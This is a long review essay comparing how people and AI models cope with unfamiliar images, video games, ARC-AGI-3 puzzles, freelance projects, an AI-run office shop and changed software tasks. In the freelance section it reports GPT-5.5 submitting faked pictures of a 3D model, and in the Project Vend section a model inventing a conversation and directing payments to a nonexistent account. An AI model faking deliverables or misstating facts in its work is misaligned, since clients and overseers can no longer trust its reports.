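CLIP learned from 400 million pictures by matching each one to the text that accompanied it on the web. It classifies a new picture by comparing it with a short description of each class and choosing the best match, so it can attempt ImageNet without training on ImageNet's labelled examples. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report that CLIP models lost about 6 points on the ImageNet retest, half as much as most earlier models. The small version also scored 44% on ObjectNet, well above ResNet-152's 29%, although the two studies may have scored their models differently.

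CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, and Fang and colleagues found that the variety of its training pictures was the main cause of its robustness. To test the effect of language, they recovered the original Flickr captions for 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained one model on the photographs with captions and another on the same photographs with ordinary labels. The two were about equally robust, so language itself was not the cause. The number of pictures was not the cause either, because earlier studies had found that training on a random sample of a collection lowers a model's accuracy but leaves its effective robustness unchanged. Captions helped indirectly, since developers can use the text that comes with a picture instead of having someone label it by hand.

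This supports Goldberg's view that machines mostly lack experience, but more of the same experience helps little. For example, a model trained on a million pictures of upright chairs gains little from another million.

### People and machines on distorted pictures

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) compared 52 models with people. They showed 90 people pictures altered in 17 ways, including added noise, rotation, false colours and reduction to a silhouette, and recorded 85,120 answers. Everyone chose from the same 16 categories, such as dog, chair and aeroplane.

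The best models beat people on 12 of the 17 kinds of picture. People did better on sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred pictures and pictures that combined one object's shape with another's surface texture. Most of these remove fine texture or make it misleading, and models tended to rely on fine texture more than people did. The size of the training collection made the biggest difference. Noisy Student, a model trained on 300 million pictures, beat people by a wide margin overall.

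People saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, followed by a pattern that interrupted further processing. Geirhos and colleagues chose this design because most of the models process a picture in a single pass, which they wanted to compare with a person's first glance. They acknowledge that people might do better with more time, so the result is weaker evidence about someone who can study a strange picture.

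The team also checked whether people and models made the same mistakes. Suppose a person and a model each get 80% of the pictures right. By luck alone they would both be right or both be wrong on

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

of them. If they actually agree in this way on 84%, their error consistency is (84 − 68) / (100 − 68) = 0.5, where 1 would mean identical mistakes and 0 no more overlap than luck would produce. Across all 17 kinds of picture, people's mistakes matched other people's much better than they matched any model's. Equal scores on one set of distortions are therefore a poor guide to the next set, which might happen to suit only one of them.

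### Had the models seen such pictures before?

CLIP may have succeeded because its training data included images similar to those in the tests. Researchers had designed the tests to be unfamiliar to models trained on ImageNet, which contains very few drawings, but CLIP was trained on images from the web, where drawings are common.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this in 2023 by removing pictures from LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures, and training CLIP again on the rest. LAION contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in a standard test of sketches, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet. For each test sketch, they removed every LAION picture that resembled it more closely than anything in ImageNet did, about 8.3 million of 201 million pictures in total.

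CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary ImageNet-trained model with the same score on the standard test would have scored about 14% on the sketches. CLIP therefore kept about 85% of its lead over such a model, which shrank from roughly 36 points to 31.

That seemed to favour real generalisation, but the filter removed only pictures similar to those in the test, such as a sketch of a dog if the test contained one like it, and left millions of drawings of other things. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, estimated that at least 6.4% of a collection filtered this way, or about 12 million pictures, were still drawings, paintings and the like. They labelled thousands of pictures by hand, trained a program to tell photographs from such artwork, and used it to extract 57 million pictures that were almost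 all photographs. A CLIP model trained only on these did noticeably worse on drawings. The team concluded that training on web data "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to unfamiliar kinds of picture.

Together, the two experiments suggest that CLIP can often recognise a sketch of a dog without having seen a similar one, provided it has seen photographs of dogs and sketches of other things, so the word "illusion" seems too strong. This transfer is useful, although it depends on having seen the style before. Most people have also seen sketches, in picture books from infancy, so the sketch test does not show how people handle an unfamiliar style.

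ObjectNet consists of photographs, so drawings cannot explain CLIP's results on it either. When the 2023 team removed the roughly 266,000 training pictures that most resembled ObjectNet's, accuracy on ObjectNet fell only from 44.0% to 43.7%. The team measured resemblance with another CLIP model, which may have missed some similarities that matter, but there is little sign that close copies produced this gain.

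### Distortions nobody had posted online

By 2025 the older distortions were a poor test, because blurred and grainy pictures are common on the web. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) invented six distortions that are rare on the web. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of tiny unrelated photographs, and another cuts it into bent vertical strips. The team tested 58 models and 19 people, who had two and a half seconds to view each picture and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

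The best model and the best person did about equally well on the mosaics, the strips and a distortion that imitates a digital glitch, although people beat every model on the most severe version of the strips. The best model did far better than the best person when stickers or geometric shapes covered parts of the object, or when a checkerboard of light and dark squares lay over it. The comparison slightly favours the models, because it takes the best of 58 models but the best of only 19 people. Still, the new distortions did not restore the large lead people had a few years earlier, although the models had probably never seen pictures altered in these ways.

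The best models matched people after training on varied other pictures, which is a problem for a simple form of the experience argument, in which a machine needs examples of each new condition. Examples still helped, and some of one model's remaining weakness came from lack of practice. It scored 45% on the mosaics and 25% on the stickers at first, then 81% and 67% after Li and colleagues trained it on 336,000 pictures with the new distortions.

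The models may also have recognised objects differently from the way people do. Their mistakes overlapped only modestly with people's, and Li and colleagues think the models probably used clues in the background. A model that recognises a boat partly by the water around it will do worse when the boat is parked in a driveway.

### Where current models still fail

Recent general-purpose vision-language models answer questions about pictures in words instead of choosing among 16 categories, so they can go wrong in more ways. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of these models, warns that accuracy may fall sharply on medical images, charts, screenshots and photographs with unusual lighting or viewpoints. It adds that models often give the same answer after a small edit that should change it, such as altering a number in a chart, and sometimes change their answer when the question is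 reworded. The overview gives no human scores for comparison, and most people would also do badly with a medical scan.

*GestaltBench* (2026) tests people and models on the same items, with the same question wording and scoring. Viewers must combine local details in a picture into a larger whole and answer in their own words. On one set of 60 items, people averaged 66.7% and none of the three vision-language models exceeded 30%. This is a large gap for November 2026, but only seven people took part across both sets, and nobody who tried them solved 13 of the 120 items.

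The gap also varied across tasks. In a looser comparison across the benchmark's 12 families of tasks, the best model outscored people on one family, 88% to 71%, but scored only 18% on another, where people scored 89%. Hints about what to look for improved the models' results, though the hardest tasks remained difficult. The models had apparently taken in some of the necessary detail but did not combine it without hints.

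These results are hard to reconcile with those on the mosaics. There too, a viewer has to ignore the small pictures and see the large one, but the best models matched people. However, Li and colleagues' models were mostly specialist classifiers choosing from a short list, whereas those in *GestaltBench* had to name the hidden thing themselves. Giving both kinds of model the same pictures, with and without a list of options, would show how much of the difference comes from their ability to see the hidden thing and how much from the way they have to answer. Training a vision-language model on similar pictures and testing it on new ones would show whether practice closes the gap, as it partly did for the stickers.

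## Learning video games never seen before

Playing an unfamiliar video game takes more than recognizing objects, as one would in a photograph. The player also has to find out what the objects do and what counts as winning, and a wrong guess may mean starting again. Most people do this easily, and researchers have tried to find out what knowledge they use.

### One game with its clues removed

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They then made versions that hid or changed some of the clues people normally rely on, but kept the layout and the shortest route the same. For each version they recruited 120 people online, who could play only once and heard nothing about the goal. The average results were:

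| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space drawn to look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with the disguised empty space, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
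| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

Rotating the screen so that things fell sideways raised the average time to about three minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys. The 20-minute figure for the hardest version probably understates its difficulty, because many people gave up.

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door were both shown as plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first.

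Dubey and colleagues concluded that the most useful knowledge is very general, such as the expectations that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. Babies seem to acquire such knowledge in roughly the order of its importance in the game. They have a basic notion of objects by two months and start grouping things by similarity at three to five months, but they don't recognise individual objects quickly until around 18 to 24 months.

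This ranking is less certain than it looks because the version with decoy blocks also lacked meaningful pictures. Removing the pictures raised the average time from 1.8 to 4.3 minutes, a factor of about 2.4. Adding the decoys then raised it to 7.7 minutes, a further factor of about 1.8. The decoys therefore added more minutes than removing the pictures did (3.4 against 2.5), but increased the time by a smaller factor.

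The team also tested a program that learned by trial and error, with a built-in reward for curiosity and no knowledge of the world. They used a smaller game because the full one was too hard for it. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or which surfaces were solid made no significant difference to the program. It slowed down only when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, needing nearly twice as many actions. Programs of this type process every part of a picture in the same way, so engineers had in effect built in one piece of what people know, which is to treat similar-looking things alike.

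People still learned much faster than the program with most of the clues gone. In a simpler game that both could finish, people needed about 3,000 inputs, or just under a minute of play, and the program needed about 4 million. At the same rate, 20 minutes in the hardest version is roughly 60,000 inputs, and that version was a bigger game than the program could solve. But these players still knew about gravity and arrow keys, and that games have goals, so their lead does not show how well people learn from nothing. When Dubey and colleagues also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they struggled to finish the game themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

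All three sources of accumulated learning seem to have helped. People get the notion of an object from evolution or the first weeks of life, their knowledge of keys and doors from culture, and their familiarity with arrow keys from their own time at a keyboard. This knowledge can also mislead them. In another small game, with a robot, a princess and some hidden rewards, 30 people assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

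### Finding yourself on the screen

Players also have to know which figure is theirs. In *Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023), De Freitas and colleagues studied this with 124 people and several simple games in which players had to identify their own figure from a set of candidates.

An obvious way to find out which figure you control is to press a key and see what moves. Suppose there are four identical figures, and the three that are not yours each move at random in one of four directions. When you press "left", each of the three has a one in four chance of also going left, so on average 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 false candidates remain. After a second press, the average falls to 3 × (1/4)² ≈ 0.19. A good player needs only a few presses, provided they realise that they have to work out which figure is theirs.

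People performed almost as well as possible, while well-known learning programs fell far short, even though such programs excel at much more complex games. A program can become very good at a game without having a general way to work out what it controls.

### Why beating one game is not enough

The computer scientist Julian Togelius and his colleagues made a broader version of this argument in a 2026 paper. They think that winning at a single game is little evidence of general ability, because small changes to the game can make the same program fail. According to NYU's summary, even a shift in colours or positions on the screen can be enough if the program learned by trial and error. Programs that plan ahead, as in chess or Go, are more general but need a fast and accurate simulation of the game, which most modern video games cannot provide. Language models have trained mostly on text, which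 contains few long records of moves and their results. Togelius and his colleagues treat programming as the exception, a kind of game with clear rules and quick feedback that models have practised an enormous amount.

*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between reusing a learning method and reusing what a system has learned. DreamerV3 uses the same training procedure for more than 150 tasks but trains a separate model for each. Newer agents such as NitroGen and Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 use one trained model across many games. SIMA 2, released in 2025, uses Google's Gemini language model to reason. It can play some 3D games that it was not trained on, according to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*.

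Togelius and his colleagues did not think this was enough. Their test, which gives an AI about as long as a person to learn a new game, would cover the top 100 games on Steam or Apple's App Store. They wrote that researchers were "not even seriously attempting" this. Togelius had already helped adapt an older collection of arcade-style games for language models, as *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes. In NYU's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, he said of the models he had tested, "They absolutely suck. All of them."

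A smaller version of the proposed test gave a similar result. *AI GameStore* (2026) adapted 100 games from the App Store and Steam charts and gave models and people the same playing time. In February 2026, the best models scored less than 10% of the human average on most of the games.

Part of this gap comes from how people make and choose games. Togelius and his colleagues note that good games are "expertly tailored to human capabilities, intuition, and common sense". A designer who draws a ladder wants players to climb it, and games that baffle everyone don't reach the top 100. Dubey and colleagues' results support this, since merely redrawing a game made people several times slower. The top games therefore suit people, and a human lead on them probably overstates the lead people would have in an environment made up at random. The lead on human-designed games still matters in daily life,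 because people also design kitchens and streets for themselves.

### Puzzle games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 removes some of this home advantage. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs AI reasoning competitions, launched it in March 2026 and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It has 135 puzzle games, 25 public and 110 private, played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and can click on a cell. The games advance only when the player makes a move, so quick reactions do not help.

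Nobody tells the player how to win. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that players also have to discover what each action does and which thing on the screen they control, which is the problem De Freitas and colleagues studied. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", but kept basic ideas about objects, geometry, physics and creatures with goals. In terms of Dubey and colleagues' experiment, they removed most of the cultural knowledge and left roughly what an infant has.

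The score for each level compares the number of actions the machine took, *a*, with the number a reference human took on a first attempt, *h*:

S = (h / a)².

A level's score is the ratio of human to machine actions, squared, so a machine that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%. Later levels count for more, and a machine earns a little extra for beating the human, up to a limit. The squaring makes low scores easy to misread, because a machine that finished every level but always took five times as many actions as the human would score only 4%.

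To find *h*, the foundation invited members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game solved. In all, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, with ten people trying each. Successful attempts took a median of about eight minutes.

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed all its levels. For many games, six or more did. The foundation rejected games that fell short of this threshold. The reference human for a level is roughly the middle performer among those who completed it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. A score of 100% therefore means playing about as efficiently as a typical successful person, which is better than the average person would do. The selection also favours people because it excludes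 any game that machines find easy but people find impossible.

### From under 1% to 100%

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that in a small preview of the test in 2025, more than 1,200 people completed over 3,900 games, while the best AI entry, a program built specially for the competition, scored 12.58%. General-purpose models did much worse on the full test. At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.50%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%.

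By late July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3% after OpenAI changed two settings. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on 55 of the private games. The model used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. It typically wrote down a game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track what was happening. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100%. The best score in ARC Prize's separate competition, whose winning systems can run offline, was 72.56%.

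Much of this progress depended on memory. A model plays through a harness, which is software that shows it the game, stores information between moves and sends its choices back to the game. With ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With another, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the software condenses the record when it grows too long. At the same level of reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other. Even at maximum effort, it scored only 62.7% with the standard harness.

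OpenAI had switched on the same two features for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

The foundation had worried about a different kind of help, in which engineers who know the test build their own ideas into the harness. Researchers at Duke University built such a harness after studying three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game but stayed at 0% on a different game. NVIDIA (2026) later raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% by adding an agent system that it describes as general-purpose.

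Keeping a model's memory intact seems fair when comparing it with people, who kept theirs when they were tested. A person who forgot everything except a few notes after each move would also play badly. François Chollet, who designed the test, accepts settings that every customer can use and that developers did not make for ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score is therefore the better one to compare with people's, while its 62.7% score shows how badly it does without the memory that people always have.

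It also counts against part of Togelius and his colleagues' argument. They thought language models lacked a way to build up knowledge over a long interaction, and that fixing this would probably take entirely new architectures. They were right about the weakness, but for these games better models and general-purpose memory overcame it within months.

The score counts only moves in the game, not thinking. People seem to think rather little before moving. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) studied how people approach 121 unfamiliar board games and concluded that they quickly imagine some play without looking far ahead. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect run cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 per game. The human testers completed about nine games in a session, so even the best-paid testers cost about $21 per game. People are still much cheaper, although prices for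 a given level of AI performance have tended to fall.

### Longer and messier games

Most video games are messier than those in ARC-AGI-3. Many keep running while the player thinks, and some take dozens of hours and introduce new rules late. The *AI GameStore* result comes closest to measuring the human lead on commercial games, but it predates GPT-6.

Newer evidence is mixed. *PlayCraft* (2026) describes GPT-6 agents that play 2D and 3D games from screenshots, use what they know about the genre, and carry lessons from one attempt to the next. This is more encouraging than Epoch AI's finding that models hardly improved at a complex board game with practice. But *PlayCraft* uses the agents to help design games, which does not require them to match a good human player.

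In *GameRecreationBench* (2026), agents play a game and then write a working copy of it, which shows how much they have understood. GPT-6 Astra came first with 55 out of 100. It scored at least 75 on fewer than one game in five, and below 50 on 40% of games. The agents did best on puzzle games and worse on games whose openings reveal little of what comes later. They also reproduced controls and rules better than endings and transitions between levels. Few people could program such a copy, so these scores don't directly measure a human advantage. But they suggest that success at short puzzles will not carry over fully to games that take a long time to explore.

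### How much practice a first attempt includes

Comparisons of learning speed usually count practice on the game itself. Popular Science, for example, reports that a curiosity-driven program may need four million actions, or about 37 hours of continuous play, whereas people usually work out new mechanics in under ten hours. The same four million figure appears in Dubey and colleagues' 2018 experiment, where people finished the game in under a minute.

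The earlier objection about a person's years of play and of life applies here too. A 20-year-old who is awake for 16 hours a day has had

20 × 365 × 16 ≈ 117,000 hours

of experience with objects, falling and other people's intentions, and often thousands of hours of other games. That is more than 3,000 times the program's 37 hours. Counting only the last minute credits the person with learning that took two decades, while the program's count includes everything it ever learned.

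This is a good objection to the claim that human brains learn more efficiently from scratch, which these experiments cannot establish. It does not count against the advantage of accumulated learning, because those 20 years are part of that learning. Dubey and colleagues' altered games are more informative than any count of steps, since they show how much slower people become when they can't use what they know.

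The same objection favours people when it is applied to language models. A model's training data may include descriptions of thousands of games, and developers could also have trained it on many imitation ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. The foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, for instance, used the correct colour code for ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without being given it. For ARC-AGI-3, the designers made the private games unlike the public ones and avoided similarities with existing video games. Memorised answers are therefore an unlikely explanation for GPT-6 Astra's score, but practice on imitation games could still have helped.

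The result's bearing on the experience version of the claim depends on how much of that practice GPT-6 Astra had. If it had plenty, the result supports Goldberg. If it had little, then reading, general training and a working memory were enough for it to match people in games that were new to both. Defenders of the experience version would then have to count text about the world as experience comparable to living in it, in which case a machine could catch up by reading, without having a childhood.

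## Paid digital work and software that changes without warning

Paid work, unlike a puzzle game, ends when a client accepts the result. Getting there can take days and often depends on standards that nobody wrote down. Work done entirely on a computer is a favourable case for AI because it involves no physical tasks and models have trained on a vast amount of text and code.

### Freelance projects

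In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly through the freelancing site Upwork. The projects include animated videos, architectural drawings, product designs and small video games. Each comes with a written brief, the necessary files and the professional's finished work. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project, and the median price was $200.

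An AI agent receives the brief and the files and must hand in finished work. Three trained evaluators compare it with the professional's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed checklists, but a design could meet every item and still look amateurish.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six of the 240. These tended to be the cheaper ones, worth a total of $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%.

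Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 36% and corrupt or empty files in 18%. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, and another drew a house that looked different from each angle. The agents did better at editing sound, designing logos, writing reports and coding interactive charts. Many failures occurred because the agents could not check their own work, especially when checking meant watching a video or playing a game.

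### From 2.5% to 41.3%

By July 2026 the best score was 16.1%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *AI打工大排行*, by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026), reported that the test had added a second agent since the first round to play a demanding client. This agent opened the files, took screenshots, compared them with the brief and sent the work back for correction until it was satisfied or the money ran out. The change targeted the weakness that Mazeika and colleagues had found.

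The budgets were also much larger. In 2025 an agent's submission cost $2.34 on average. In 2026 an agent could spend up to $50 on each project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The rise from 2.5% to 16.1% therefore reflects better models, better checking and more money, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

The next rise was larger. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). It scored 41.3%, or about 99 projects, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Fable 5.1 had scored 17.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%. If Anthropic ran both versions of Fable with similar tools and budgets, most of the increase came from the model itself.

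In just over a year, the share of projects on which the professionals led fell from nearly all to slightly less than 60%. Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation, because 230 of the 240 projects are private. Developers may have trained their models on similar work, which would fit Goldberg's view that machines mostly lack experience. The checking agent is harder to explain on that view, because it only makes the model review its work and gives it no new experience of freelancing.

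People still have to grade the work. 新智元 reports that AI judges gave GPT-5.5 a score almost three times too high. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its shape.

### What a fixed brief leaves out

Mazeika and colleagues wanted projects that one person could finish alone and that evaluators could judge on the spot. They therefore left out team projects, open-ended jobs, and work that depends on talking to a client, such as tutoring. They also left out work whose value takes time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They instructed the agents not to ask questions.

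This removes much of what makes freelance work open-ended. A client who sees the first version of a logo may realise that she wanted something else, and an experienced designer learns to expect this, but in the index the client cannot change her mind. The freelancer who did the original job also supplied the brief, and Mazeika and colleagues made sure it contained enough information to complete the project. The agent therefore starts with details that the freelancer may have had to ask the client for.

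Other choices make AI look worse. The team excluded content writing because AI could already do many of those projects. The team also compared AI with professionals who were known to have completed the job, but a second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes fail too. If a second freelancer would match the first on, say, 80% of projects, the fair human score to compare with Fable 5.2's 41.3% would be 80%, not 100%.

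A job inside an organisation also depends on months of shared context, such as knowing which figures the director distrusts. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for employees, including the two that scored highest on its general index of AI capabilities. Missing context may be part of the reason, though research tasks may also be harder than the average freelance job.

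### A shop run by a model

Anthropic tested a longer and less predictable job in Project Vend. Working with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, it let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet on which customers paid. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office's messaging system. It could search the web and keep notes. Andon Labs staff restocked the shop and acted as the wholesaler.

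The shop started with about $1,000 and ended the month with less than $800. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost about $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. After another customer asked for a tungsten cube, it bought a batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. Customers talked it into giving discounts and free goods. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

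Claudius's strangest behaviour, which nobody fully explained, came at the end of March. It described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, then announced that it would deliver orders in person wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

The discounts are more relevant to the question of experience. One employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end the discounts, but was offering them again within days. Its training data certainly included plenty about profit margins, but it lacked the habit of acting on that information, which most shopkeepers acquire after losing some of their own money.

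In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop expanded to New York and London and mostly stopped losing money. Claudius ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. It also had better tools, including customer records, a web browser and a stock list that addressed the problem of selling at a loss by showing what it had paid for each item.

One of the most effective changes was a procedure Anthropic introduced that made Claudius research prices and delivery dates before quoting them. Previously, it had quoted low prices and optimistic dates as soon as anyone asked. With the procedure, customers paid more and waited longer, but the quotes were realistic. A second agent, which acted as chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was added, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it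 refused them.

Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the procedures over the same period, so it is impossible to say exactly how much the better models contributed. The stock list and the compulsory research are most clearly connected to the earlier losses. Human businesses worked out both practices long ago, so part of the improvement came from people passing on what they had learned. This supports the view that accumulated learning matters, but it also shows that people can easily pass some of it on to a machine.

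Some weaknesses remained after all the changes. Claudius was ready to lock in a price for a large quantity of onions months in advance, until someone mentioned that American law has banned trading in onion futures since 1958. It also offered to hire a security guard for less than California's minimum wage. Anthropic suspected that many such problems came from training the models to be helpful, which made them act more like an obliging friend than a shopkeeper.

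No person ran the same shop for comparison. Anthropic's employees enjoyed trying to trick Claudius, and a student in a first job might also have given away too much. But most people would have taken the $100, and few would have needed a second warning about the discounts.

### Changing the rules of a game

Customers caused the changes in Project Vend, and nobody controlled when or how they happened. DARPA's SAIL-ON programme introduced changes deliberately, in games and other tasks. It divided coping with a change into detecting it, characterising it (working out what kind of change it is) and adapting to it.

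*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* describes a change to Monopoly that shows the difference between detecting, characterising and adapting to a change. In the American version, the two most expensive properties, Boardwalk and Park Place, are both blue, and a player has to own both before building on either. If Boardwalk turns lime green, a colour that no other property has, a player detects the change by noticing the new colour, characterises it by realising that Boardwalk is now a group of its own, and adapts by buying Boardwalk and building on it immediately. If both properties turned lime green, a player could ignore the change because they would still form one group.

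The programs had to cope during play, without stopping to retrain. Holder and colleagues explain how SAIL-ON scored them against the baseline program, which made no attempt to adapt. The main score was

reaction = (program's performance after the change) / (baseline's performance before it).

Suppose the baseline wins 60% of its games before the change and the adaptive program wins 45% afterwards. The reaction score is 45/60 = 0.75, so the adaptive program wins at three quarters of the baseline's original rate. A separate score compares the two programs after the change. If the baseline now wins 20%, the adaptive program's share of their combined performance is 45/(45 + 20) ≈ 0.69. A share of 0.5 would mean the two programs did equally well.

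The results did not support a simple sequence of detecting, characterising and adapting to change. A program's performance after a change did not depend directly on how accurately it had detected the change, and characterising the change did not help significantly. Some programs did well without adapting because their methods had never relied on whatever had changed. Similarly, a cook who tastes the soup before serving it will season it correctly without noticing that the salt is stronger than usual.

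Change harms the performance of some fixed strategies much more than others. *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* tested 10 poker strategies under five rule changes, and 30 strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose whether to cooperate, under 20 changes to the pay-offs. Some strategies' performance barely dropped, while some poker strategies did badly after rule changes that looked harmless.

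For a comparison with people, *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) used Angry Birds, a video game in which the player fires birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. It made one change to the game for each of SAIL-ON's eight types of novelty. In one, gravity pulled everything upwards, in another, round wooden objects became magnetic, and in a third, a storm began after the first bird died. Applying each change to five kinds of problem, such as rolling an object into a pig or dropping one on it, gave 40 combinations.

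Gamage and colleagues designed every changed level so that solving it required dealing with the change. For example, a player might have to roll a ball up a ramp under reversed gravity. People did far better than all 11 programs tested. Some programs that were good at the normal game became much worse after a change. Those that did adapt usually took longer than people, even though the team told the learning programs when the change happened.

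That was a large human advantage in 2023, but the programs were small, built or trained for Angry Birds, and one of them fired at random. None had a language model's general knowledge. GPT-6 Astra has since matched people on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games, which also hide their rules, so the Angry Birds result is no longer a good guide to the size of the gap. Testing current models on the same 40 combinations would show how much of it remains.

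### Changing the software under an agent

Office software changes often, usually without its users' consent. An update moves a setting, or a program rejects a file it used to accept. In their September 2026 study, Singh and colleagues used a system called AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection) to create changed tasks that imitate this.

AGNI works in several steps:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts an ordinary task eight times by typing commands into a computer. The task stays in the study if at least one attempt succeeds.
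2. GPT-5.5 then studies the attempts and lists what they took for granted, such as a command behaving in the usual way.
3. It designs a change that makes one of these assumptions false, and writes a new solution that works despite the change. The instructions and the marking stay the same.
4. AGNI keeps the changed task only if the old solution fails and the new one succeeds. GPT-5.5 must also solve it at least once in eight fresh attempts, by adapting and not by cheating.

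One task is to count the lines marked ERROR, WARNING and INFO in a set of log files. AGNI saved the same files in a different text encoding, which puts an invisible extra byte after each letter, so an ordinary search for "ERROR" finds nothing. GPT-5.5 flagged the zero counts as suspicious but repeated the search and reported that there were no such lines. In another attempt, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini treated the zeros as suspect, examined the raw bytes, identified the encoding and got the right counts.

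Singh and colleagues gave seven models five attempts at each task. On the easiest of three sets of tasks, the results were:

| Model | Success on original tasks | Success on changed tasks | Attempts at changed tasks that repeated a failed approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 15.2% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 17.4% |
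| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 27.8% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 40.7% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 28.1% |

Average success fell from 84.1% on the original tasks to 53.4% on the changed ones. On the two harder sets, it fell from 63.6% to 37.6% and from 56.2% to 39.8%. A model's success on the original tasks poorly predicted its success after the changes. GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks but scored almost 13 points lower on the changed ones.

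These figures do not predict how often an agent will fail at work, because AGNI discards every change that leaves the old solution working, and many real updates are harmless in this way. Singh and colleagues also chose the final tasks to cover a range of difficulty. But they had GPT-5.5 rate how likely each change was to occur in practice, and 72% scored four or five out of five, so most are at least recognisable problems.

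### Where the agents went wrong

Failing to notice that something was wrong explains only part of the drop. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised an unexpected result in about 80% of their attempts at the changed tasks. GPT-5.5 then nearly always worked out the cause and found a way round it, doing both in 77.5% of attempts. Grok-4.20 found the cause in 55.3% and a way round it in 47.1%, and was more likely to try the same thing again.

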